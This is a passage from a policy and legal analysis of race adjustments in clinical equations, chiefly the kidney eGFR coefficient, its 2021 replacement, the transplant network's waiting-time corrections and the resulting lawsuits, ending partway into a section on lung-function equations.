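The investigators attributed the difference to muscle mass, citing earlier studies in which Black people had more muscle on average. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, judged that evidence poor because the studies used convenience samples and unvalidated measures of muscle. They also report that trial staff assigned race by skin colour, although Delgado and colleagues describe it as self-identified. The analysis counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as white.

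Few people at the time saw the adjustment as a slight. Researchers had finally included Black patients in studies of measured GFR, and the new equation was more accurate than the 1976 formula in a separate study of African Americans with high blood pressure.

In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, nearly a third of them Black, and produced a better equation with a smaller race multiplier, 1.159. The group again suggested muscle as the explanation, and again had no muscle measurements to put in the model. Many of the Black participants came from the high blood pressure study, which had excluded people with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease. Almost half of that study's participants had incomes below $15,000 a year.

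Tests abroad further weakened the muscle theory. Mohottige and colleagues recount that the race-adjusted equations performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and that the multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of African ancestry in Europe. If the multiplier had reflected a trait shared by people of African descent, it should have worked in those places too. It seems to have described the particular Americans who took part in the studies, for reasons nobody had identified.

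### The two equations and one patient

The 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^A × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here S is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and A is the patient's age in years. The constant κ (kappa), the creatinine level at which the curve changes slope, is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent α (alpha) is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. "Min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets and "max" the larger, so the first factor affects the result only when creatinine is below κ, and the second only when it is above.

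The 2021 equation has the same form and no race term:

eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^A × 1.012 [if female]

The values of κ are unchanged, but α is now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.

A 55-year-old man has a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL. Dividing by 0.9 gives 4, so the "min" factor is 1. The 2009 equation multiplies 141 by 4 to the power −1.209 (0.1871) and by 0.993 to the power 55 (0.6795), which gives 17.9. If the hospital has recorded him as Black, the laboratory also multiplies by 1.159 and reports 20.8. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.1895 × 0.7103, or 19.1, whatever his race.

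| Equation | Not recorded as Black | Recorded as Black |
|---|---|---|
| MDRD, with race | 17.7 | 21.4 |
| 2009, with race | 17.9 | 20.8 |
| 2009, race term deleted | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

With the race adjustment, this man cannot start his waiting time, although a white man with the same blood test result can. At his age, he would qualify only when his creatinine reached about 3.7, while the white man would qualify at about 3.3. Under the 2021 equation, both would qualify at about 3.5.

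All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty of the estimate. Roughly one result in eight differs from the measured GFR by more than 30%, so a reported 19.1 could mean a true value of 15 or 27. Random error of that size makes some patients eligible for the transplant list too early and others too late, whereas the multiplier moved every Black patient away from eligibility.

### Campaigns, quick fixes and critiques

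Medical students and trainees started the campaign against the coefficient. The two kidney organisations credited students, residents and other trainees with leading the call when they announced a replacement in *National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology Release New Way* (2021). Titus (2021) reported in a magazine for laboratory doctors that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the coefficient in 2017 and is widely thought to have been the first hospital to do so.

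Other hospitals then made their own changes. At San Francisco General, a few faculty members and trainees lobbied the laboratory without most of their colleagues knowing. The laboratory kept reporting both numbers but relabelled them "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass". Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, thought this stereotyped ethnic groups even more than before. The new labels also left doctors to guess which one fitted each patient, and any doctor who guessed by skin colour was still using race to choose the number.

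Then, in 2019, Nwamaka Eneanya and two colleagues argued in JAMA that the race coefficient treated a social category as biological and could delay care for Black patients. In 2020, in the New England Journal of Medicine, Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones listed the kidney equation among race-adjusted tools from across medicine. That September, four members of Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review such tools.

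In a more cautious 2020 article, Powe pointed out that changing the equation would affect drug doses, kidney donation and who could join research studies, as well as transplants. By then, two hospitals in the same city could report different kidney function for the same patient from the same blood test result.

### How the task force chose

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force chaired by Powe and Cynthia Delgado. Its 14 unpaid members included patients, laboratory specialists, a pharmacist, and Eneanya, one of the critics. They began by telling one another which way they leaned. They kept their deliberations confidential and agreed not to comment on social media.

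The work took ten months and more than 40 sessions. The members heard from 97 experts and about 450 students, clinicians, patients and relatives. They identified 26 ways of estimating GFR and narrowed these to five. They judged each one on whether laboratories had a standardised test for it, how easily laboratories could adopt it, how diverse the underlying data were, how well it matched measured GFR, how it would affect care and research, and how it would serve patients.

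The requirement for diverse data ruled out seven of the 12 approaches that did not use race, because they came from populations with no Black people. The equation for cystatin C, another substance the kidneys filter from the blood, needs no race term, but it was less practical because only about 2% of American laboratories could run the test in-house in 2021.

In September 2021 the task force recommended that all laboratories immediately adopt the 2021 equation. It also called for much wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm a doubtful result, and for research into better markers. The CKD-EPI group had made the new equation by refitting the whole model to the 2009 data without race. Titus quotes Greg Miller, a member of the task force, insisting that this differs from deleting the race term from the old equation, because refitting also changes all the other coefficients.

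The process was unusually thorough for a medical formula, but it was not independent. Four of the task force's 14 members had co-written the study that produced the winning equation, including Lesley Inker, who led it. In their interim report, Delgado and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had conclusively attributed disparities in health or care to the race coefficient. The members decided that they did not need such proof to replace it, which is a useful precedent for a duty that concerns the *risk* of discrimination.

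### Reaching the transplant threshold later

The most direct evidence of how the coefficient could harm patients came from Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*. They used the records of 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease, whom seven American centres recruited from 2003 to 2008 and followed for up to 15 years. For each yearly blood test, they calculated eGFR with and without the 2009 coefficient, and noted when each version first fell below 20.

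Of the 1,616 people who started with an eGFR of 20 or above, 462 crossed the threshold with the coefficient and 589 without it. Removing the coefficient raised the rate of crossing by 35% overall and by 81% among people whose eGFR was already below 30 when they joined. The median time to crossing fell from 13.9 years to 12.0.

Both versions of the equation used the same blood tests, so the whole difference comes from the arithmetic, not from hidden differences between patients. But for the same reason, the study could not establish that doctors referred anyone late. Some doctors may have ignored the race coefficient for patients near the referral threshold, and some patients who crossed the threshold would not have been fit for a transplant.

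Whether an earlier crossing is correct depends on true kidney function. Zelnick and colleagues had direct measurements for 311 of the participants, all with a measured GFR between 15 and 45. On average, the equation overestimated GFR by 3.1 with the coefficient and underestimated it by 1.7 without. Among participants with a measured GFR of 20 to 25, it overestimated by 5.1 with the coefficient and by 1.3 without.

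This favours dropping the coefficient, though less strongly than it seems to. If researchers select people because their measurement was low, they include some whose measurement was low by chance, and any estimate will tend to look too high for them. The error without the coefficient ran from 1.7 too high in the lowest band to 5.9 too low in the highest, which is the pattern such selection produces. The paper also reports a better correlation with measured GFR without the coefficient (0.75 against 0.61). That comparison should not count as evidence, because in a group of only Black patients the coefficient multiplies every estimate by the same number, which cannot change an ordinary correlation.

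When the researchers used a cystatin C equation, which has no race term, 448 people crossed the threshold. That was about as many as with the race coefficient, which suggests the coefficient caused no delay. But the cystatin C equation overestimated measured GFR in this group by 5.6, more than either version of the creatinine equation, so it is a poor way to check this.

### The case for keeping the coefficient

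Defenders of the race coefficient start with its accuracy. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argued that the race-based equations led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients who had the same measured GFR. This idea of fairness is attractive, and critics do not answer it just by observing that race is a social category, because a social category can still be correlated with creatinine.

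The CKD-EPI group tested the options on 4,050 people from 12 studies that it had not used to build the equations. The table gives the median error in GFR units and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

| Equation | Error, Black patients | Error, others | Within 30%, Black patients | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
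| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, with cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by about 3 units more than other patients'. But the 2021 creatinine equation has a larger gap, about 7.6 units, in the opposite direction. It also introduced an error for non-Black patients, whose kidney function the old equation estimated accurately. The group tried changing the share of Black people in the data from 0 to 100%. This changed how much of the error fell on Black and non-Black patients, but the gap between them stayed the same. As long as the equation uses only creatinine, age and sex, someone has to decide how to divide the error, because statistics cannot settle it.

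A separate study led by Chi-yuan Hsu reached a similar conclusion. According to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, Hsu's team found that creatinine equations without race systematically misclassified patients, even after the team allowed for other influences on creatinine. This result weakens the case on both sides, because the difference between the groups is real in American data but muscle does not fully explain it.

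Drug dosing is the most practical objection. Doctors reduce or withhold many drugs when eGFR is low, so an estimate that is too low can deprive a patient of treatment and one that is too high can expose him to a toxic dose. SGLT2 inhibitors are diabetes drugs that also protect the kidneys. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* (Shrestha, Haq and colleagues, 2024) explains that doctors can start them at an eGFR of 20 or above. At 20.8, the man in the example can start the drug but cannot join the transplant list. He can join the list at 19.1, but his eGFR is then too low to start the drug if he is not already taking it.

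Accurate estimates of kidney function matter more with cancer drugs because the gap between a useful dose and a dangerous one is often narrow. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that the studies behind these equations typically included no cancer patients. Some oncologists still use the 1976 formula to set doses.

The other worry is that the 2021 equation would overdiagnose kidney disease in Black adults and miss it in non-Black adults. Shrestha and colleagues cite a projection that it would give more than 400,000 Black adults a new diagnosis, which they welcome because it should bring earlier care. Williams objects that a projected 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis. The CKD-EPI group's own projection for non-Black adults was lower, at about 3.2 million.

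The same projections suggest that many of these changes would be mistakes. The old equation estimated that 14.3% of Black adults have kidney disease, and the 2021 creatinine equation raises that to 16.3%. The 2021 equation that adds cystatin C, the most accurate of the equations without race, gives 13.9%. For all other adults, the three equations give 11.7%, 10.3% and 11.0%, respectively. If the combined equation is closest to the truth, doctors using the new creatinine equation would diagnose kidney disease too often in Black patients and too rarely in everyone else.

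These are good reasons to be uneasy about the 2021 creatinine equation, but they don't justify going back to the old one. The old equation raised a patient's result by 16% if he was recorded as Black, which a clerk might decide by looking at him, and it had no correct answer for someone with one Black parent. The new equation's errors are about the same size for Black and non-Black patients, and the overall share of estimates within 30% of measured GFR has barely changed. Black Americans develop kidney failure almost four times as often as white Americans, so for them a late referral is probably more harmful than an unnecessarily early one. The accuracy figures also come largely from people whose kidneys work fairly well. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the test data had a measured GFR below 30, so those figures are of very little use to a transplant clinic.

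Deleting the race term from the 2009 equation is the weakest option for a hospital that owes reasonable efforts, though it looked the most natural in 2017. It ends the difference in treatment, but it leaves Black patients with the largest error in the table and puts only 59% of them in the correct stage of disease, compared with 63% when the term was included.

### Uptake and effects since 2021

Laboratories are slow to change equations on their own. International guidelines had favoured the 2009 equation for years, yet in 2021 more American laboratories still used the MDRD equation than the 2009 one. The new equation needed no new blood test, and laboratory directors told Titus that switching mainly meant reprogramming their systems and warning clinicians. Miller's laboratory in Virginia had switched by December 2021, and San Francisco General and the large reference laboratory ARUP were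 planning to. *Improving Equity in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*, guidance from the laboratory medicine association ADLM, repeats the recommendation that every laboratory adopt the new equation immediately. The national transplant network has since gone further by requiring race-free estimates and correcting past waiting times.

Professional support has been broad but not universal. The European federation for laboratory medicine kept the 2009 equation but omits the race term for everyone, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a 2024 review. This is defensible in countries with few Black patients, since the 2009 equation is more accurate for everyone else, but it leaves all the error with Black patients. In the United States, the American Society of Transplantation's *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* endorsed the task force's recommendations. After a board meeting in July 2025, the society marked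 that endorsement as being for "historical reference only", which does not commit it to bringing the race term back.

Evidence of what happened to patients is still more limited than the projections. At Beth Israel Deaconess, 26% of Black patients joined the transplant list before starting dialysis in the years before the 2017 change, compared with 70% of white patients. The share of Black patients who did so then rose steadily. Nine patients qualified only because the hospital had dropped the race coefficient, and they gained an average of 476 days of waiting time. Before-and-after figures from one hospital are not enough to separate the equation's effect from that of other changes there, but the nine patients' gain follows directly from the calculation. The hospital had deleted the race coefficient rather than refitting the equation, so the 2021 equation would have helped somewhat fewer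 of these patients.

A recent study from Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, compared the equations in a multiethnic population. As expected from the American projections, the 2021 equation classified more people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin as having kidney disease, and fewer people of other origins. But its classifications matched those of the 2009 equation in at least 98.9% of cases. Most people in a general population are far from any threshold, so the choice of equation makes no difference to their care.

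That also makes the task force's neglected second recommendation cheaper to follow than it sounds. A hospital can send out a cystatin C test only for patients whose creatinine result falls close to a treatment threshold, such as 20 for a transplant or the cut-off for a drug, because these are the only patients for whom the remaining error is likely to change a decision. Replacing the equation takes a few days of programming, and a hospital of any size should have done it. A large hospital with a kidney clinic would find it hard to explain why it had not also offered the second test to patients near a threshold.

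## How the kidney consensus became binding

When the kidney task force reported in September 2021, no written rule required any hospital to follow its recommendations. Within a year, every hospital that lists patients for a kidney transplant had to stop using race-based eGFR for that purpose. From January 2023, those hospitals also had to search their waiting lists for Black patients who had lost waiting time because of the old equation, and get that time restored.

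Both orders came from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national system that matches donated organs to patients. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a private nonprofit, has long run it under a federal contract. Hospitals enter their patients into UNOS's software, which ranks them each time a kidney becomes available. Waiting time is the main factor, and each day is worth 1/365 of a point. Adults can start earning points when their GFR falls to 20 or they start dialysis, so the equation used to estimate GFR affects their ranking.

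| Date | Step | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | The task force recommends the 2021 equation | Nobody |
| July 2022 | The network bans race-based eGFR for listing | Transplant hospitals, for new calculations |
| August 2022 | The network proposes correcting past waiting times | Nobody |
| January 2023 | The network orders the corrections | Transplant hospitals, for everyone on their lists |
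| May 2025 | Paragraphs (b) and (c) of 92.210 begin to apply | All covered entities, for every clinical use |

### What each transplant programme had to do

The network's board voted unanimously for the ban on 27 June 2022, according to the law firm Baker Donelson, and the ban took effect a month later. It did not help patients already waiting, so someone who had joined the queue three years late because of the race term was still three years behind.

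That August the network asked for comments on a remedy. Programmes would have 365 days to review their lists, but OPTN described participation as "encouraged, but not mandatory". By the time the board approved the policy in December, it had become compulsory. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* required each programme to:

1. Write to every kidney candidate on its list, of any race, to explain the review.
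2. Find the candidates registered as Black whose records showed an eGFR above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it.
3. Send the network the qualifying result for each of them, with the name and signature of the patient's physician or surgeon.
4. Write to every candidate again to say whether they qualified.
5. Send a statement by 3 January 2024, signed by the programme's director or a deputy, that it had notified everyone and applied for every eligible candidate.

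Programmes could start with a reporting tool that, according to UNOS's *Implementation notice*, identified the candidates they had registered as Black. OPTN told programmes to keep assessing newly registered patients after the deadline. Even a hospital that had never used the race term had to check. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Transplant Quality Corner* (2023) pointed out that its patients might have race-based results from before their referral.

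This is a duty to identify and mitigate, like the one in 92.210, but it specified whom a programme director had to check, what to look for, what to send and when to finish.

The policy notice sets no penalty for missing the deadline, but the network has general powers to press its members to comply. A transplant hospital must belong to the network and follow its rules to receive Medicare and Medicaid payments, and the network can publicly declare a member not in good standing. No programme appears to have lost payments or good standing over these corrections. The signed statement probably mattered more from day to day, because few directors would want to sign a false one.

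### How the network measured the lost time

The policy accepted two kinds of proof. A programme could send an old laboratory report that printed one result for Black patients and another for everyone else, or it could recalculate an old result without race. The two methods can lead to different outcomes. Suppose the 55-year-old man in the earlier example once had a creatinine of 3.4 mg/dL. The 2009 equation gives 22.3 with the race term and 19.2 without it, so a report with both numbers qualifies him for a correction. The 2021 equation gives 20.5, which does not qualify him. Deleting the race term is the worst of the repairs for treating patients today, but here it took little work and erred in the patient's favour.

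The network was also generous in crediting time before registration. Ordinarily, a low eGFR starts the clock only once a hospital has registered the patient, whereas dialysis counts from its first day even if registration comes later. Dexter Welch, a Black patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, started dialysis in April 2018 and joined the list in 2019. In late 2023 the hospital found a test from September 2011 that showed an eGFR of 23 with the race term and 19 without it. The network credited him with 2,417 days, the time from that test to his first dialysis. Under the ordinary rule, a white patient with a result of 19 in 2011 and the same later history would have received none of those days.

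The credit is therefore based on the assumption that Welch's doctors would have registered him in 2011 if they had seen the lower number. Many doctors would not have. But nobody can now establish what a particular doctor would have done, and hardly any patients would succeed if they had to prove it. This generous assumption makes other patients in the queue wait longer, while the hospital that used the equation loses nothing.

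Only patients registered as Black qualify for the correction, so it is itself a racial classification. It comes close to fitting the Department of Justice's exception for remedying past discrimination. Each patient needs a document showing that the race term raised his own result above the threshold. A challenger would do best to attack the assumption about registration.

### Results across the country

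By January 2024 the network had processed 14,494 corrections. About 27,500 Black patients were on the kidney list when the first lawsuit began in 2023, so roughly half of them gained time, allowing for turnover on the list. Programmes continued making corrections after the deadline, and the total had reached 21,119 by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, as HealthDay (2026) reported from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine. Together these patients gained 51,061 years of waiting time.

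The researchers also examined whether the extra time led to transplants. Among 181,314 candidates, the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. Both rates then fell at the same pace, probably for a shared reason. The comparison with other candidates makes the study much better evidence of the policy's effect than a before-and-after count.

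If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, a gain of that size for Black candidates, who were 31% of the total, would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for other candidates. The study detected no such loss, perhaps because the number of kidney transplants was growing in those years. Individual patients may still have lost a particular kidney to someone whose waiting time had been corrected.

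### Results at one hospital

National totals do not identify the candidates whom the policy missed. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access to Kidney Transplantation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) followed the 274 Black candidates whom UNOS had identified for review at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. A total of 109 (39.8%) received a correction. For another 104 (38%), the hospital could find no qualifying laboratory record. The other 61 had already received a transplant, left the list or died.

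The 109 patients gained an average of 2.7 years. The median was 1.7 years, and individual gains ranged from one month to 21 years. By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney.

The 39.8% figure is a share of all 274 Black candidates UNOS listed for checking, so it should not be read as the hospital's success rate. The researchers call all 274 eligible, but some of the 104 without records may never have had a qualifying result, for instance because their kidneys failed suddenly. Among the 213 patients who could still benefit, 51% gained time. The researchers cite rates of 26% and 54.3% at two other centres and suspect that different ways of searching records explain part of the difference.

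The missing records expose a weakness in the policy, which defines an eligible candidate as one who "has documentation" of the two results. Searching less therefore left a programme with fewer eligible candidates. A programme that searched only its own computer system could truthfully state that it had applied for every eligible candidate, even if the decisive blood test was in a family doctor's files.

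Obayemi and colleagues write that older results are scattered among emergency departments, family doctors and commercial laboratories, and they cite reports that some health systems erased their race-based values. Some transplant centres asked referring doctors and patients to look for old results, but the policy did not require centres to ask. The researchers suggest employing staff to help patients request records, or requiring centres to document what they did to help.

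Either step would probably pass Hand's test. Suppose a record search takes three hours of staff time and costs $150. Running the search for all 104 Northwestern patients would cost $15,600. If a quarter of the searches succeeded and each of those patients gained the median 1.7 years, the hospital would recover about 44 years of waiting time, at a cost of roughly $350 per year recovered. A hospital that skipped the search would have satisfied the network's policy but would have a weak claim to have made reasonable efforts.

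A single deadline also allowed delays that mattered to patients. *Is the patient Black?* (Durham, 2025) tells the story of Craig Merritt, who was on several hospitals' waiting lists. He learned about the policy in 2023 from a letter sent by a hospital in Alabama. In July, surgeons removed one of his kidneys because of cancer. On 3 November, two months before the deadline, a hospital in South Carolina told him that his credited waiting time had doubled, and he had a transplant three days later. Staff at two Philadelphia hospitals corrected the waiting times of 405 patients, 122 of whom received a kidney sooner as a result.

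The policy could not help patients who never reached a waiting list. Durham notes that no database counts the Black patients who died before they could join a waiting list.

### Lawsuits by patients

The letters the network required also told patients they might have a legal claim. At least ten people have sued UNOS since 2023, according to Word In Black (2026), and some have sued their hospitals too.

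Anthony Randall was among the first to sue. In December 2022, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles called him in for a kidney. He waited 17 hours without food or drink, then learned that he was the backup and that another patient had received it. He alleges that he would have received a kidney by then if his waiting time had been corrected. The hospital wrote to its patients about the policy in March 2023, and he filed suit in April for himself and other Black patients.

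In *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center* (2024), the federal trial court in Los Angeles let the main claims proceed. These were claims against UNOS under Title VI and California's civil rights law, and against Cedars-Sinai under the same California law and for breaching a duty of loyalty to its patient, partly because it had not promptly corrected his waiting time. The court dismissed Randall's request for an injunction because he had received a transplant by then. It rejected the argument that he had sued too late, because he had no reason to suspect an injury before the letter arrived.

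The case has no outcome yet. In February 2026, the judge was still considering whether Randall could represent a class of patients, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026). There appears to have been no ruling since.

Welch's case against UNOS and Vanderbilt went further into the evidence. In his February 2025 opinion (FindLaw, *Dexter Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*), the judge considered Vanderbilt's defence that race-adjusted equations had been the national standard of care. That argument might have won a malpractice case, but the judge thought it missed the point because Welch was alleging discrimination. He refused to apply Tennessee's malpractice statute for the same reason, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2025). He dismissed the claim that Vanderbilt had breached a duty of loyalty,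 for lack of evidence about which employees were responsible.

The judge relied heavily on Vanderbilt's own documents to assess intent. Students and trainees there had questioned the race term in 2019. In July 2020 a senior executive announced that the hospital would stop reporting it, as part of an effort to remove "sources of racism". Staff then drafted a notice telling patients that the formula had changed, and deliberately avoided mentioning race in the notice. The judge held that a jury could find that Vanderbilt had discriminated intentionally or had been deliberately indifferent to discrimination it knew about.

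This ruling sent the dispute to a jury and did not find Vanderbilt liable. Its reasoning is strongest on the simplest point, that the formula raised Welch's result because of his race. The theory that Vanderbilt was indifferent is harder to reconcile with the dates. The equation could have delayed Welch only before he started dialysis in 2018, two years before the executive's memo. The network had no procedure for restoring the lost time until January 2023, and by then Vanderbilt had made him inactive on the list because of his poor health. The hospital was slow during 2023, but it is difficult to see how that kept him from getting a kidney.

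The case will also worry hospital lawyers because Vanderbilt dropped the race term 14 months before the task force reported, and its explanation became evidence against it. The better lesson is to follow up with past patients when changing a tool, though a hospital could instead conclude that it should write nothing down. In 2020, without waiting for the network, Vanderbilt could have told its Black patients that the old equation might have delayed them and started collecting their old results.

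Title VI applies only to recipients of federal financial assistance, so it may not cover UNOS. The judge in Welch's case held that the government buys a service from UNOS rather than subsidising it. But in February 2026 a judge in Georgia let a Black veteran's Title VI claim against UNOS proceed, Law360 reported. Hospitals cannot avoid Title VI this way, and Vanderbilt did not dispute that it receives federal assistance.

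### Pressure from regulators and health departments

Public officials outside the transplant system have mostly asked questions and tried to persuade. In August 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to the heads of 30 hospitals asking which decision tools they used and how they checked them for racial bias. No state attorney general appears to have brought a case over the kidney equation. In New York, the city health department's deputy chief medical officer, Toni Eyssallenne, works with a coalition of doctors, nurses, researchers and community health workers that campaigns against race-based algorithms. She told Durham that every change to these algorithms had taken years of advocacy.

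OCR's involvement has more legal weight. OCR discussed the kidney equation in its draft regulation of August 2022, days after the network's ban took effect, and again in the final version and in the January 2025 letter. A hospital that still uses the race term would struggle to claim it didn't know about the problem. In Welch's case, UNOS argued that press releases and news coverage should have alerted a patient to it. The judge rejected that as unreasonable for a sick man on a waiting list, but a hospital employs people to follow such news.

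Paragraphs (b) and (c) of Section 92.210 now also cover uses of the equation that the network cannot regulate. The network's ban applies only to listing patients and counting their waiting time. A hospital could obey it and still use the race term to set drug doses or decide when to refer someone to a kidney specialist.

### Whether the consensus or the mandate created the duty

One explanation of these events is that medical opinion created the duty and the network merely wrote it down. The argument runs as follows:

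1. The leading professional bodies announced that the race term could harm Black patients and recommended a replacement.
2. Any competent hospital should have known of that announcement.
3. The replacement cost very little.
4. A party that must act reasonably must take a cheap precaution against a serious risk that it should know about.
5. Hospitals therefore had a duty to replace the equation, even before anyone ordered them to.

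Good evidence supports the rival explanation that hospitals had no duty until the network imposed one. The network first proposed voluntary corrections, then decided they had to be compulsory. Northwestern dropped the race term in November 2021 but assigned staff to correct waiting times only when the mandate took effect in January 2023. For lung tests, by comparison, the American Thoracic Society endorses only a race-free equation, but that is a recommendation, and Durham reports that the race-adjusted version is still in use.

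Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Northwestern could not have corrected anyone's waiting time earlier, because the network controlled the records and had no procedure for correcting them. Many laboratories did change their equation before the ban, prompted only by the task force's recommendation.

Each side is partly right, because the fourth step in the argument for consensus applies only to a party that already has a legal duty to act reasonably. Hospitals now have that duty under 92.210, so a professional consensus can change what the law requires of them without a new rule. In the autumn of 2021, before paragraphs (b) and (c) existed, a hospital that kept the race term risked a malpractice or Title VI claim, but it had no general duty to search for such tools and reduce their risks.

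The old transplant rules show how much legal effect a consensus can have without a mandate. In a proposed class action covered in Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*, UNOS argued that its policy had been "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function. If so, the network set the threshold at 20 and left the choice of formula to the profession. The race term determined when Black patients could join the waiting list because doctors and laboratories had agreed on it, and no network rule had to mention race.

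The consensus made the old equation unreasonable wherever a duty of reasonableness applied, but the task force had only told laboratories which equation to use from then on. Backdating 21,000 patients' waiting times to correct for its past use required someone with authority over the queue, who could set one test for every hospital and accept the results.

### Why the kidney case was unusually easy

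The transplant network could restore the waiting time that patients had lost because of the equation. Waiting time is a number in a database, so the network could add days to it without asking a court or paying anyone. Most discriminatory tools do harm that nobody can reverse in this way. If the heart failure score kept a patient from a specialist in 2022, calling her back now would not restore her heart to its earlier condition.

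The harm was also easy to count, because one threshold and one formula determined it. Everyone agreed on what to look for, and a clerk could check the result with two numbers. Harm from the heart failure score is harder to count, since doctors weigh the total with other facts before deciding on a referral. No outside body keeps a national list of the patients they decided not to refer, so each hospital would have to identify its own.

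Hospitals also had a tested replacement, so none had to choose between a biased equation and no equation. Not every tool has such a replacement. Durham counts 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties moving away from such tools, but most of these specialties have no central body that could order every hospital to change on the same day.

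One of these advantages is within a hospital's control. Many old kidney reports printed the result with and without the race term, so a programme could see years later how the term had affected a particular patient. A commercial AI model usually returns a single score. To work out later what score the patient would have received without race as an input, the hospital needs to have kept the inputs and still be able to run the same version of the model. Storing the inputs is cheap, and a hospital that does so will not end up without records for 38% of its patients.

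## Lung, heart and childbirth scores: where removing race had mixed effects

Three other tools lost their race adjustments between 2021 and 2023, with more mixed results than the kidney equation. Their results suggest that a hospital can't simply remove race from every score it uses. Race-neutral lung values open some treatments to Black patients but may prevent others from having an operation. New heart equations greatly reduce the number of Americans who qualify for cholesterol-lowering statins, and affect a larger share of Black adults than of white adults. A revised childbirth calculator predicts higher odds of a vaginal birth after a caesarean for Black and Hispanic women, but it is unclear whether those predictions are accurate.

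### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a patient can blow out in one second and in a whole breath. Software compares both volumes with the prediction for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. A result between 80% and 120% of the prediction usually counts as normal. Doctors use the percentages to diagnose and grade lung disease. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, an article about veterans' hospitals, the percentages can also affect chemotherapy doses, disability benefits and who may work as a firefighter.

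Until recently, most laboratories also adjusted the prediction for race. *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now* (Sporn, Conner and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who claimed that Black people's "deficient" lungs justified enslaving them. The modern adjustment owes a lot to a 1974 study of 244 asbestos workers, described in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025). In that study, Black and white men needed the same breathing capacity for a given amount of exercise, which suggests that race is irrelevant to whether someone is fit to work. But healthy Black men had lower lung volumes on average, and this finding had more influence. The American Medical Association (AMA) added a fixed adjustment for Black patients to its guide to rating impairment in 1984. The American Thoracic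 Society (ATS), a professional body for lung specialists, followed in 1986.

Employers and insurers saved money as a result. In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers could not join a class action over asbestos because they did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. A Maryland judge eventually rejected the argument.

The race adjustment in lung tests is large. In *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, Black Americans were predicted to breathe out an average of 3.5 litres in one second under the equation for white people and 3.0 litres under the equation for Black people. A Black man with these average predictions who breathes out 2.5 litres reaches 71% of the first and 83% of the second, which is normal. The first equation classified 36.9% of Black participants as impaired, and the second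 9.3%. Undark's *The Downstream Effects of Fixing a Racist Lung Test* (2024) describes a worker with severe symptoms whose lungs tested as normal. After he mentioned that one of his parents was white, staff changed his recorded race from Black to white, and the same test then showed significant disability.

In April 2023 the ATS recommended a single equation, GLI Global, for everyone. As *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out, it is a weighted average of the older race-specific equations, so it averages the differences between groups without explaining them. If the average prediction is about 3.2 litres, the man who blows 2.5 litres is at 78% of it, just below normal.

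Madhusoodanan, in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*, reports on a projection of the consequences by James Diao and colleagues. They applied the 2012 race-specific equations and GLI Global to the same breathing tests from a national health survey, then scaled up the results to the US population. About 12.5 million people would gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. The net changes for Black and white Americans include:

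| Outcome | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment other than obstructed airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Lungs too weak for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
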